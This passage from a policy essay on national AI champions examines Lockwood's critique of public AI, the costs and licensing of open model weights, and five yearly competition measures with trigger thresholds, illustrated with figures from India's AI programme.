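Glenn Lockwood, who has worked in both government supercomputing and the AI industry, criticizes the Vanderbilt paper in *A critique of the call for public AI*. Lockwood's main objection is that governments can't hire the necessary people. Vanderbilt expected "more affordable mission-driven staff", but Lockwood answers that nobody with the right skills is affordable by public standards. Even good pay would not be enough, Lockwood argues, because the best engineers also want a clear mission and a workplace that supports them.

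This objection is strong against a public frontier laboratory but weaker against smaller public projects. In 2025 two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a fully open model trained on a public supercomputer. It was well behind the frontier, but it showed that public institutions can recruit enough people to train a large model. A public body with ARIA's freedom over pay could probably recruit a little better, though it still could not offer shares.

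Lockwood also accuses Vanderbilt of ignoring how well governments and companies already work together. American national laboratories buy supercomputers from private suppliers, and private contractors run some of the labs. Much of the software for training AI is open source, so governments can use and improve it without building their own. *Public AI* largely agrees, since it accepts that public projects will depend on commercial chips and does not ask for public control of every layer. The disagreement is therefore mostly about Vanderbilt's full public system, and Lockwood seems right that copying the whole industry would waste a lot of money.

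Even a badly run integrated company can harm rivals if it controls something they need. This answers Lockwood, who asks whether integrated companies are a real threat, since Intel designs and makes its own chips and has fallen behind Nvidia, which only designs them. If integration brings few benefits, separation should also do the champion little harm. The Deutsche Telekom case shows why a rule set in advance is useful, even if existing competition law already covers discrimination against rivals, as Lockwood suggests.

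Finally, Lockwood doubted that a large technology company would ever withhold its products over a political disagreement. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026 makes Vanderbilt's worry look more reasonable. A government with its own model would not have faced Anthropic's limits, although some of those limits, such as the one on mass surveillance, protected the public.

### What openness costs

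A champion that publishes its model weights helps every domestic developer. In India, Sarvam AI agreed to do this after public pressure. Outlook Business' *Sarvam AI to Open‑Source IndiaAI Mission’s Foundational LLMs* reports that critics had asked why a model built with taxpayers' money should stay closed when privately funded start-ups were giving theirs away.

Security is the strongest reason for keeping a model closed, since users can remove the safeguards from published weights. For a model above the danger threshold, the champion could license access to vetted rivals and keep the weights on its own servers. This would preserve some competition, but rivals would still depend on the champion, so they would need protection from a margin squeeze.

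Publishing also costs the champion revenue, and the loss depends heavily on timing. If a model earned 50 in its first six months and its revenue then halved every six months, its lifetime revenue would approach 100. Publishing the weights after six months would put the remaining 50 at risk, and publishing after a year would put 25 at risk. Requiring publication after a year would let the champion keep at least three-quarters of its revenue and still give other developers a useful model. The delay would have to be shorter if open models from abroad were already better by then.

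Foreign companies can use published weights too. British taxpayers might pay for a model that an American cloud company sells back to British hospitals. The licence could charge very large companies, much as Meta requires those with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission to use Llama. Charging would protect some revenue, but the model would no longer be open source in the usual sense, and the licence would be hard to enforce in some countries. Companies also benefit from models published in other countries, as Mistral did by using a Chinese one. A government should worry less about foreign use of an old model than about foreign companies taking most of the public compute, which is also much easier to limit.

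### Five measures to publish every year

The competition authority, not the ministry that backs the champion, should check each year whether the market is still open. The trigger readings below are reasonable starting points. A government should adjust them to its own market before the champion gets its first payment.

| Measure | Reading that should trigger action | Another possible explanation | First response |
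|---|---|---|---|
| New domestic AI developers | A fall of a quarter in two years, with no similar fall abroad | Founders prefer to build applications | Ask founders and investors why, and widen access to compute |
| Private investment outside the champion | Two years of decline while it rises in similar countries | One huge deal raised the starting figure | Publish limits on the fields the champion may enter |
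| Champion's share of public compute and AI contracts | More than 40 per cent of compute, or more than half of contract spending | The champion made the best bids | Enforce the cap and hold new competitions |
| Staff flows | The champion hires three researchers from domestic rivals for each one who leaves to join or start one | The champion is new and growing | Check its contracts and limit the use of public money to outbid rivals |
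| Distance from the frontier | The champion falls three months further behind in a year | Foreign leaders have sped up | Apply the funding contract's stopping rule and compare the best domestic rival |

The authority has to choose its figures carefully, because different measures of one company's share of state support can vary widely. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* reports that Sarvam received ₹98.68 crore (about $11 million) towards its computing costs from India's early subsidy programme, which had paid out about ₹111.85 crore in total. If the two figures cover the same payments, Sarvam received 88 per cent of the money, but its 4,096 chips were only about 12 per cent of the more than 34,000 in the programme. The difference may be partly because Sarvam started early. New Kerala's *India AI Mission Builds Foundation with 38K GPUs* (2026)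 reports that India had shortlisted twelve teams to build models by February 2026. The authority should publish both shares and track how they change.

None of these measures directly shows what would have happened without the champion. Investment in other developers can rise even while the champion is crowding some of it out. If it grows from £500 million to £550 million at home but by 30 per cent in similar countries, it might have reached £650 million without the champion, which may therefore have displaced up to £100 million. But those countries may have champions of their own, and a single funding round the size of Fractile's could reverse the result. Three-year averages and counts of deals are less sensitive to one large investment.

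The authority could also estimate the harm by comparing fields within the country. If the champion sells legal software but not medical software, the authority could check whether investment grew more slowly in legal start-ups than in medical ones. This comparison overstates the harm if investors move their money from legal to medical software, and understates it if they avoid both fields because they expect the champion to enter medicine next.

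To improve its evidence, a government could ask investors for confidential forecasts before it announces the champion, then compare them with what happens. When several developers have equally good applications for public compute, it could choose among them by lottery and track how the winners and losers do. This would show how much scarce chips help a young company, and so how much harm a champion might do by taking them. It would not measure the effect of investors' fear of a state-backed rival.

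The authority will therefore have to act on incomplete evidence. When a reading crosses its trigger, the first response should take effect within three months unless ministers publish a good reason to wait. If the authority later finds a different cause, the champion will have lost some chips or faced an extra competition for a contract. Waiting for proof could do more harm, because a developer that has closed and lost its researchers may never reopen.
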